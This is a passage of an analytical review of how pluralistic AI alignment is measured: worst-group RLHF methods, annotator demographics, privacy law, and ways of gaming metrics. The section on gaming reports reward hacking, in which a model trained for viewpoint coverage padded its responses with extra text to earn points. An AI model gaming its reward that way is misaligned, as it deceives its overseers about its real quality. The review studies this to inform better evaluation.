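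The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of groups whose members GPT-4 simulated. When the groups in the first pair were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained language models, and the figures are these models' win rates against the original Tulu model when GPT-4 compared their answers.

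| | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, majority | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Pair 1, minority | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Pair 2, majority | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Pair 2, minority | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, majority | 55.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% |
| Pair 3, minority | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

With a 10:1 split, standard training produced a model that served the preferences of all three minorities worse than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF served them better, with no apparent harm to the majorities. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training its reward models on equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the first column, where its advantage for the minorities is 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the study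 also didn't directly test whether the method makes responses represent more viewpoints.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Scores fitted to comparisons have no natural zero, so adding the same amount to all of one group's scores could change which group appears to have the lowest reward without changing any predicted choice. Comparing groups is therefore meaningful only if something else puts their scores on a common scale. The method also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate how badly a model serves them.

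### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences only from that group's data, so it is least accurate for the smallest groups. In standard theory, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with a hundredth of the data has a margin ten times as wide.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tried to reduce this error by using what the groups have in common. Their reward model has a shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, and a small separate part for each group. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and also fairly short. In a mathematics task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. Both tasks used formulas and scoring models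 in place of people.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The numbers are the minority's average scores. A model trained with the same worst-group target, but on both groups' true preferences, which no real developer would have, scored 0.808 on reviews and about 0.415 on maths. Sharing a layer helped at every minority size in the review task. In the maths task it helped only up to 10%, and separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. A shared layer can pull a group towards everyone else's preferences, so it is worth using only while the group's own data is scarce. MaxMin-RLHF's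 maths scores also rise and fall irregularly as the minority grows, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

Mukherjee and colleagues show that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal distribution of responses is most spread out. A group with no strong preference among responses would have such a distribution, so a training method that prioritises the group with the lowest reward may favour a group that cares little about the outcome over one that cares a lot.

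### Collecting better data about badly served people

Another way to help small groups is to collect more of their preferences. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model guess which response each person would prefer. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues' method chooses whose guessed preferences to replace with real answers. Three larger models estimate where a small model's guesses are wrong, and the method repeatedly buys the human label that would most raise welfare, as measured by the function with ρ. In this use of the function, a person's "satisfaction" is only the accuracy of their labels, measured as 1 minus the average squared error.

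Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on four collections of synthetic personas, with enough budget to buy 20% of the labels. In the African collection, average accuracy for the worst-served tenth was 77.1% with no purchased labels, 81.8% with randomly chosen ones and 87.5% with the method set to ρ = 1. Lowering ρ to −5, which gives badly served people extra weight, added only 0.08 to 0.29 points for the worst-served tenth across the four collections. Most of the benefit for badly served people therefore came from finding the wrong guesses.

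Deliberately favouring a group had a much larger effect. When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, with ρ at 1, that group's accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points. The group also took more than a third of the budget, and accuracy fell both for the worst-served personas and on average. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced these drops in accuracy.

The researchers then trained language models on the labels and tested how well they predicted preferences, including those of personas held out from training. With a fifth of the labels, the method achieved 72–105% of the improvement that buying every label would bring for the worst-served tenth. The researchers also compared four settings of the welfare function in two of the collections. For personas seen in training, the setting hardly affected the finished model's accuracy, with each measure differing by at most 0.13 points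 between settings.

Better predictions don't guarantee better answers, so 13 people also ranked the responses of four trained models by how well they suited a described persona. The method's average rank was 2.30, against 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for a model trained on all the true labels. The model trained on all the labels came first more often, in 38% of cases against 27% for the method. The raters judged answers for fictional people rather than answers to their own requests.

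### Predicting who is dissatisfied

Most users never rate a reply, so a developer may need to estimate their satisfaction from the conversation. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) used 1,300 conversations in which one person gave another emotional support. The person seeking help rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5 every two messages. The paper counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high, and classed users as a minority if at most 60% of their ratings were high. These users accounted for 18.6% of the conversations.

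The minority gave high ratings to 44% of the messages offering emotional support, such as reassurance, and 33% of those offering practical help, such as suggestions and questions. The majority gave high ratings to 94% and 91%, respectively. An average dominated by the majority would make the two approaches look almost equally good.

The researchers trained two versions of a model to predict ratings and matched each user with the version that gave their conversation a higher probability. In the best setup, the F1 score for detecting minority users' low ratings rose from 0.29 to 0.80. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual cases a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

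This is less impressive than it looks because minority users, by definition, give many low ratings, and always predicting a low rating for them would score roughly 0.72 to 0.80. The model learned more than that, since it still identified some of their high ratings, though less well than before (0.46, down from 0.53). Its score for identifying low ratings from majority users also fell, from 0.21 to 0.08, so a developer using it would miss most of the occasions when a usually satisfied user was unhappy. All these scores are probably too high because they come from the validation data that the researchers also used to pick the best round of training.

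Fu and colleagues then used the two versions to guide the training of a single final model. On the full set of users, the model's score for detecting low ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.36 in one setup. In another, it scored 0.33, slightly below the 0.34 from standard reinforcement learning. The study tests how well the model predicts satisfaction, but doesn't test whether anyone received better replies.

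### Giving different people different answers

All the worst-group trade-offs in the school-phone example arise because everyone gets the same model and nobody states a position. With each person's view as input, the model could give everyone a reply they would rate 5.

The coffee test described earlier covered 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, including ones based on age, gender and expertise. Brodkey and colleagues let the choice of coffee depend on people's groups, which brought the worst-served group closer than Nash learning did to what its best single choice would have given it (a ratio of 1.08, against 1.28). Unlike worst-group satisfaction, this ratio doesn't penalize a method because one group dislikes every coffee.

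Compared with serving the four coffees at random, methods that learned one policy for everybody raised average satisfaction but lowered satisfaction for several groups. The ratio for the worst-served group was only 1.12 with random serving, so learning from everyone's votes left the worst-served group further from its best option than ignoring the votes did.

Random serving did well partly because none of the coffees was terrible. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them wrong. Random serving was the worst method for the worst-served group, with a ratio of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the method that used group membership. That last method requires knowing which groups each person belongs to, both during training and whenever an answer is chosen.

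## Which metrics need to know who the annotators are?

Brodkey and colleagues' most successful method required data on which groups each person belonged to. Many metrics can be computed from anonymous votes. The personal data a metric uses determines which failures it can detect, and some of that data is hard to collect lawfully.

### What each metric requires

| Metric | Data needed about people |
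|---|---|
| Win rate, overall average rating | One vote or rating per person |
| Viewpoint coverage from opinion clusters, local stability | Several votes or ratings linked to the same person |
| Overall survey match | Each respondent's answers and population weight |
| Subgroup survey match, demographic worst-group satisfaction | Each person's answers and demographic labels |

A website can calculate a win rate without knowing whether two votes came from the same visitor. OvertonBench requires each person's votes and ratings to share an identifier, which can be a random number. Local stability also requires linked votes, because it concerns users who prefer one omitted model to every model on a list.

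If a poll reaches half as many young people as it should, its population weights count each young respondent double. The pollster needs respondents' ages to calculate the weights, but a researcher comparing a model with the overall result can use the weights without knowing anyone's age.

Researchers measuring a subgroup match also have to decide who belongs to the subgroup. Williams and colleagues counted people as liberal if they placed themselves at 1, 2 or 3 on a ten-point political scale, as conservative if they chose 8, 9 or 10, and as neither if they chose 4 to 7. They counted respondents born in or before 1980 as "old people", a definition they took from a Reddit forum.

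Some coverage measures do not use groups. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) estimates the range of human responses from a sample of texts, without specifying groups, opinions or values in advance.

### Checking that a sample is representative

A metric that doesn't use information about the annotators can still mislead if they don't represent the intended population. Suppose 80 of 100 voters are under 35, and 60% of them prefer model A to model B, while only 30% of the older voters do. A wins 54% of the votes. In a population where 30% of adults are under 35, A would win only 39%, but no one could tell that from the votes alone.

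*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found that model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. The researchers work for the recruitment platform Prolific, and their study, HUMAINE, had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each chat with two anonymous models at once and choose between them. Among people aged 18–34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first of 28 models in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth and tenth. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The models are now out of date, but a leaderboard with mostly young voters could still misrepresent older people's preferences among newer ones.

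Matching a sample to the population on a few characteristics doesn't guarantee a match on others. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a sample chosen to reflect US adults by gender, age and political party. Its participants were more optimistic about AI than the public, and 31% were Protestant, compared with 46% of the public. People who are optimistic about AI may rate chatbots more generously, and weighting by age or party wouldn't necessarily correct for that.

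OvertonBench's clusters don't use demographics, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues needed demographic data to match their 1,208 participants to the US population and to test whether their LLM judge predicted some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. They detected no difference by sex or ethnicity. The judge's average error differed by political party, but party explained only about 0.15% of the variation in errors.

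### Dividing people by age or by opinion

Comparing average ratings across demographic groups can miss the people a model serves badly. In the school-phone example, suppose 50 of the 100 people are under 40 and the other 50 are 40 or older. In each age group, 30 people want a full ban, 15 want a lessons-only ban and 5 want no ban. Model P gets 30 ratings of 5 and 20 ratings of 1 from each group, for an average of 3.4 in both.

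| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average by opinion | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Lowest average by age group | 3.4 | 2.84 | 3.8 |

When people are grouped by age, P looks perfectly equal and ranks second, although 40 people give it the lowest possible rating. It ranks last when they are grouped by opinion. Knowing people's ages doesn't help here because age and opinion are unrelated.

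Opinion clusters have the opposite weakness. Suppose 20 of the 100 people write in a dialect that Model R often misunderstands, so they all rate its replies 1. The 20 are 12 supporters of a full ban, 6 supporters of a lessons-only ban and 2 opponents of any ban, in the same proportions as everyone else. R's average ratings by opinion fall to 3.4, 3.4 and 1.8, but these averages don't show that dialect speakers give R an average of 1 while everyone else gives it 3.8.

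The same thing could happen on every topic. People fall into different clusters on phones, taxes and religion, so the dialect speakers would never form a cluster of their own. If researchers linked each person's ratings across topics, they would see that the same 20 people were always dissatisfied, but they would still need to know something about those people to work out why.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic labels are best used to define and audit a reference population, not to assume that everyone in a group shares one viewpoint. An evaluator who wants to catch both kinds of failure needs to compare ratings by opinion and by social group.

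### How many people does a group need?

Small groups produce imprecise results even in large studies. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 24 members in a sample of 1,208. If half of them say they are satisfied with a model, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/24) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be 30% or 70%. To reduce the margin to five points, researchers would need about 384 members of the group, which means a random sample of about 19,200 people. Recruiting extra members of the group is cheaper, but requires knowing who belongs to it beforehand.

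Results for individual questions are even worse, because OvertonBench has about 60 raters per question and would average only about one from a 2% group.

Combining characteristics makes groups even smaller. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared models with groups of people who had rated the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts. Each text had an average of only six ratings, so the researchers combined at most two characteristics, such as race and gender. In one example, four men and four women gave an online comment the same average offensiveness rating. The men's ratings were near the middle of the scale, while the women's were more spread out, with two at the lowest point and one at the highest. With only four people in each group, this difference in spread could easily be chance.

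Small samples can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Model Q's survey match with the whole population is 1.00, but its average match with four people drawn at random from that population would be only 0.83, because four people rarely divide 60/30/10. With one person, it would be 0.67. A group with fewer respondents would therefore seem to get a worse match even if the model represented every group equally well. To check their comparisons, Occhipinti and colleagues used similar numbers of annotators for each group and tested whether models predicted a group's most common answer.

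### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling makes small-group estimates less erratic by combining a group's own average with the overall average. In a simple version,

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = n/(n + s²/t²)

Here n is the number of people in the group, s is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and t is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. The weight w is larger when the group has more members or when groups differ more from one another.

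Suppose 24 people give a model an average rating of 2.8, while the overall average is 3.8. If s is 1.2 and t is 0.3, w is 24/(24 + 16) = 0.6, and the estimate for the group is 3.2. With 240 people it would be 2.86. In practice, researchers have to estimate s and t from the data.

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the ratings, researchers have no reason to expect a particular group to be unusual. It usually reduces error across many groups, and makes a small group less likely to look badly served just by chance. But if a small group really is unusual, partial pooling pulls its estimate towards everyone else's. In the example, a group whose true average was 2.8 would tend to get an estimate of about 3.2, which makes the model appear to serve the group better than it does.

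Petrova and colleagues used a more elaborate version for HUMAINE. They had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of 22 demographic groups. With 28 chatbots there are 378 possible pairs, so each group averaged only five to seven comparisons per pair. Their statistical model gives each chatbot an overall score, then adjusts it for a person's age, ethnicity and politics. Because the model only adds these adjustments together, it would miss much of the problem if a chatbot were unpopular with older Black users but not with older people or Black people in general.

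To get a national result, the researchers then weighted their estimates by each group's share of the census population. This step, called poststratification, can require very narrow groups. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) divided the US population by age, sex, race or ethnicity, education, state and income, which gives 2,577,744 possible combinations. No ordinary survey has respondents in all of them, so the statistical model has to estimate results for the rest.

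Poststratification also assumes that participants resemble non-participants with the same characteristics. Weighting can correct for having too few people over 55, but it can't correct the bias that results if those who join an online research platform view chatbots more favorably than others their age.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applied related statistical models to people's judgments of chatbot safety. These models give a range of plausible values for each estimate, which is more informative than a single score when a group is small.

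### How much do demographics predict?

Demographic labels are useful for comparing groups only if the groups differ. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness (how well the chatbot recognized the user's feelings).

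The researchers found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated responses about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These figures come from a type of regression in which percentages normally describe changes in odds, not in average ratings. On that reading, if a White participant had a 50% chance of giving at least a certain rating for emotional awareness, a comparable Black participant would have a 59% chance.

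A person's group is a poor guide to their individual ratings. The paper lists 20 possible links between the five qualities and participants' gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and seven were statistically significant. Age, for example, was linked only to helpfulness. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

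The responses all concerned gender and came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as someone who believed in patriarchy. Chatbots don't typically produce responses like these. People's own gender may matter less when they judge travel advice.

Ali and colleagues also trained seven models on different groups' ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored text from the models trained on women's ratings as about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than text from those trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points when they kept only the majority's rating of each response. Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, but averaging the ratings doesn't, and it reduced toxicity by 23 points. Neither keeping every rating nor averaging them requires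 demographic labels.

Studies of other kinds of judgment also tend to find real but limited differences between groups of annotators. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness varied most by age. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled election-related social media posts for problems such as hate speech. The significant links between their labels and their education, politics and area of residence measured about 0.07 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which characteristics such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

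Groups of annotators can differ widely even when the items they label account for most of the variation in their judgments. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributed 92% of the variation in people's judgments of whether tweets were sexist to the tweets themselves. Yet Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of labelling a tweet sexist. If a White annotator had a 50% chance of doing so, a Black annotator's chance would be about 85%, but if the White annotator's chance were 1%, the Black annotator's would be about 5%. A dataset full of obvious cases can therefore make group differences look unimportant, even if they are large on borderline ones.

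Combinations of demographic characteristics may predict annotators' ratings better than single ones. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations contribute substantially to explaining the ratings, whereas an earlier study that used one characteristic at a time found no benefit. But a detailed combination may fit only one or two annotators in a dataset, so a model could use it to recognize individuals without learning anything about their group. Comparing predictions based on demographics with predictions based on anonymous annotator IDs can help detect this, but *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies reporting a benefit from demographics didn't make that comparison.

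### Describing people by their values

An alternative is to describe what a person seems to value. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second language model then used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers compared the second model's accuracy when it was given the value profile, demographics, the original ratings or no information about the person.

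The original ratings were the most useful for prediction. Value profiles preserved more than 70% of the ratings' predictive information in each of the four largest datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgments. Profiles predicted ratings better than a full set of demographics in every dataset with demographic data except OpinionQA, where political affiliation was a strong predictor, as might be expected in a survey about politics.

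Sorensen and colleagues also assigned each person to one of a few shared profiles. Grouping people by two profiles predicted chatbot safety ratings better than grouping them by country. With four profiles for the same ratings, the groups cut across demographic groups almost evenly. In OpinionQA, four profile groups predicted answers better than political ideology alone. One consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method had no access to those labels. Grouping people by values and by demographics can therefore produce similar groups on some questions and very different ones on others.

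The comparison favours value profiles in one respect because, unlike demographic labels, they come from a person's ratings on the same task. They may therefore capture habits, such as rating harshly, as well as lasting values. Only one of the six datasets, PRISM, recorded which chatbot replies people preferred, and it was too small for a confident comparison.

Value profiles also can't replace demographics in an audit. A developer might use a profile to predict that someone will dislike a reply, but can't use it to check whether the model serves one ethnic group worse than another. For that reason, Sorensen and colleagues still see a case for collecting demographic data.

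### Can a language model imitate the missing groups?

A developer without enough annotators from a group might tell an LLM judge to rate responses as a member of that group would. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open models. When the models were given no demographic description, their ratings came closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

Adding a description tended to move the ratings toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for judgments of offensiveness, and grew when the description combined two characteristics. For models trained to follow instructions, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average across groups. Versions of the models without that training didn't show the same imbalance. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had real ratings from people in each group.

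### Privacy, consent and the law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the collection of many of these labels. Article 9 generally prohibits processing personal data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs. It also covers trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. Age, gender and education aren't on the list, but other data-protection rules still apply to them.

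A metric can fall under Article 9 of the GDPR even if it uses no demographic labels. Votes on abortion or gun control can reveal a person's political opinions, and linking several votes to one person reveals more. Value profiles can too, and may describe beliefs the person never chose to disclose. Partly for this reason, Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but removing names may not make data anonymous. In a group of 24 people, someone's age, location and occupation could easily identify them.

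The main exception for this kind of research is explicit consent "for one or more specified purposes". An annotator who agrees to share their religion for an academic study hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company use it to personalize a chatbot. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* also lists exceptions for research and statistics, subject to safeguards. The UK's amended version of Article 9 keeps the prohibition and the consent exception, and also requires the processing to have a legal basis under Article 6(1).

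People also need a real opportunity to refuse. Ali and colleagues let their 1,095 participants decline any demographic question, and three withheld their age, 18 their gender and 32 their ethnicity. These people had signed up for paid research, so chatbot users might refuse more often. If the members of a group who distrust a company are the least likely to share their data with it, the group's measured satisfaction will be too high.

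According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 extends the legal basis for processing sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" for detecting and reducing bias in AI systems. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this provision, Article 4a, from a proposal to change the GDPR, which would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

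The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), otherwise leaves the GDPR's protections in place. It also excludes AI models developed solely for scientific research, so academics who study such models would probably still need the GDPR's own exceptions.

It is unclear how far the provision on bias extends to measuring preferences. Checking whether a chatbot misunderstands speakers of a minority dialect plausibly counts as looking for bias, but collecting people's religions to learn which tone each group prefers may only be market research. The National Law Review reports that, before the amendment passed, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended limiting such processing to clearly defined cases with robust safeguards. A developer may also struggle to argue that demographic labels are strictly necessary if opinion clusters or linked ratings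 would reveal the same problem.

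## How can a score be raised without serving people better?

Gaming a metric means raising its score without any gain for the people whose preferences it should measure. This may be possible whatever data the metric uses, and it doesn't have to be deliberate. Training can produce a model that exploits a flaw in the metric without anyone intending it, and an evaluator can make a choice that unintentionally favours one model. Developers, annotators and evaluators have different opportunities for gaming because developers control the model's answers, annotators control the ratings, and evaluators control the questions and groups.

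### Tuning a model to the survey

Model P argues for a full phone ban in every reply and picks that option every time in the survey, which gives it a survey match of 0.75. If its developer looks up the published result and trains the model to spread its survey answers 60/30/10, the match rises to 1.00. But P still argues for the full ban whenever someone asks about phones, so its mean rating is still 3.4, and 40 of the 100 people still give it the lowest rating.

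The developer could get most of the increase in the match score without using the survey result. Raising the temperature until P's survey answers split 60/20/20 would give a match of 0.95, even though that split doesn't show which of the other two positions is more popular.

This could probably work on real models, since Jo raised a Llama model's match in both ways, and Song and colleagues found only a weak link between questionnaire scores and everyday replies. Neither study documents a developer using the gap between scores and replies to inflate a score.

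The usual defence is to test the model on questions that its developers haven't seen. This would expose a model that had only memorized published results, but not one that had learned to predict how the public divides on new questions. P could therefore score well on unseen questions and still argue for one side in conversation. Evaluators can catch this by sampling P's ordinary replies and counting the positions they take, which brings its score back to 0.75. But somebody has to sort the free text into the survey's options, and Model R's two-sided replies don't fit any single option.

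### Training a model for coverage

A developer can raise a model's viewpoint coverage score by having it list more views, or by training it to produce whatever an automated scorer counts as a view. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small open models to cover more viewpoints. Their experiments show how such training can go wrong and how hard it is to verify the result.

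Their training data pairs everyday situations with reference perspectives, most of which a language model wrote and people then checked. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers with a list of perspectives, followed by a summary for the user.
2. A similarity model compares the listed perspectives with the references. Two count as a match only if each is the other's closest remaining partner and their similarity reaches a threshold.
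3. The response earns up to 1.5 points for the share of references it matches, up to 0.3 for not repeating itself and up to 0.2 for following the format.
4. The learning algorithm makes responses more likely if they score above the average for the same situation.

When Fu and colleagues removed the 0.3 points for avoiding repetition, the model's responses kept getting longer. They call this reward hacking because the model was adding text to gain coverage points instead of adding distinct perspectives. The extra text didn't help on a separate test of how well responses matched the references. For situations with five references, this model scored 53.9, against 54.6 for the model trained with the full reward. Restoring the 0.3 points stopped the growth in length, but the penalty for repetition needs careful tuning, because the test score fell to 43.7 when avoiding repetition counted as much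 as coverage.

The results also depend on the test. On the researchers' test set, a trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when told to give several perspectives. On OvertonBench's questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.441 to 0.428. This is probably partly because the test set comes from the same source as the training data, which describes perspectives as values, rights and duties. The trained models write in those terms. When asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, one listed ten perspectives, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. The instructions for GPT-5.4 suggested historical, technical and economic viewpoints instead, which are less likely to match the references.

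### A different question for the judge

Fu and colleagues scored the models on OvertonBench's questions using an LLM judge with modified instructions. The original judge estimates whether a person would feel that the response as a whole represents their view. The modified judge checks for at least one clear perspective in the response that matches the person's view. It gives a 4, the threshold for coverage, if that perspective is "sufficiently prominent", and a 3 if it is diluted or buried.

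The researchers changed the instructions because, in their view, the original version often favours a response that takes one side over a response that presents several. The concern is reasonable, since a supporter of a full phone ban may not feel that a two-sided reply represents their view. The researchers call the result an adjusted evaluation, not a replacement for the original benchmark. The prompted models used for comparison also gave several perspectives, so the change doesn't obviously favour the trained models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.337 when prompted and 0.428 after training.

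But the two versions measure different things. Suppose a reply spends one sentence on each of ten positions on school phones, including the three that people hold. If the modified judge finds each position clear enough, coverage is 1. The 100 people might still rate the reply 3 for how well it represents them, because most of it is about other views, and coverage would then be 0.

The study reports no human ratings of coverage to confirm the gain. Its judge also had less information than OvertonBench's, because it received only a person's written view and not their ratings of other responses. In the OvertonBench pilot, a larger Gemini model had predicted ratings poorly from written views alone. The study therefore shows that training increased the number of views a language model could find in the responses, but not that more people would feel represented.

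The researchers trained against the similarity model and tested with a separate judge. A model trained directly against a judge could learn to exploit errors like those OvertonBench's judge makes. Separate scorers reduce this risk, but they can share a weakness, such as accepting vague statements as matches. Human raters are the stronger check, despite their cost and the noise from small clusters.

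Two other defences address long lists. The validity measure that Wu and Bodhwani propose would penalise views that nobody holds, and prevalence weights reduce the gain from adding rare ones. If R added a case for no ban that satisfied its ten supporters, its coverage would rise from 2/3 to 1, but its weighted coverage would rise only from 0.90 to 1.00. The same weights also reduce the penalty for ignoring a real minority.

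### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck, even though win rates come from people's votes and the developer can't look up the right answers in advance. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The best of the 27 scores will typically be about 20 points too high. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, a small advantage that can still move a model up several places in the ranking.

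Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena over three months, shortly before it released Llama 4. They identified 10 from Google over the same period. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, a competing developer.

To see how much scores vary by chance, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the ranking site's operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both cases, as we would expect for the identical copies. The gap between those copies shows how a developer could gain places by luck alone.

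The likely size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, as the company behind the site is now called, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. A gain of that size would fit a standard error of about 5 points, so much of the disagreement is about how widely the variants' scores vary.

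Arena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best models. This is a fair point when the variants really differ, because choosing the one voters prefer can benefit users with similar tastes. Private testing becomes gaming only to the extent that the winning score reflects luck or habits that please no one but the site's voters.

Singh and colleagues looked for that kind of specialization by training a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mixture. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way.

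The clearest real case is Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. The original score was for a different model from the one Meta had released, so it was poor evidence of what the public would get. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

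The site has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, and it keeps that label until enough new votes come in. Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, developers whose models appear on the site before general release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. The site removes any model that turns out to differ.

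Developers can still test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw models they haven't released. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. The policy includes neither rule, and it doesn't specify whether private votes still count toward the score after release. If they do, a score that was 20 points too high at release would still be about 10 points too high after an equal number of new votes.

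Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to a developer's choices. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that start partway through a conversation. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

### Annotators who misreport

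Annotators who care how the finished model behaves may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for whoever is worst off, can reward an annotator for lying.

Their example has two annotators, here called Anna and Ben, and two possible responses. Each response has two features, which could be practical detail and warmth. Response A has half a unit of each, and response B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Anna values only detail, at one point per unit. Ben values both features, at half a point per unit.

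| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's true value | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Anna's value if she claims to dislike warmth | 0 | 3/4 |
| Ben's value | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest value if Anna is honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest value if Anna lies | 0 | 3/8 |

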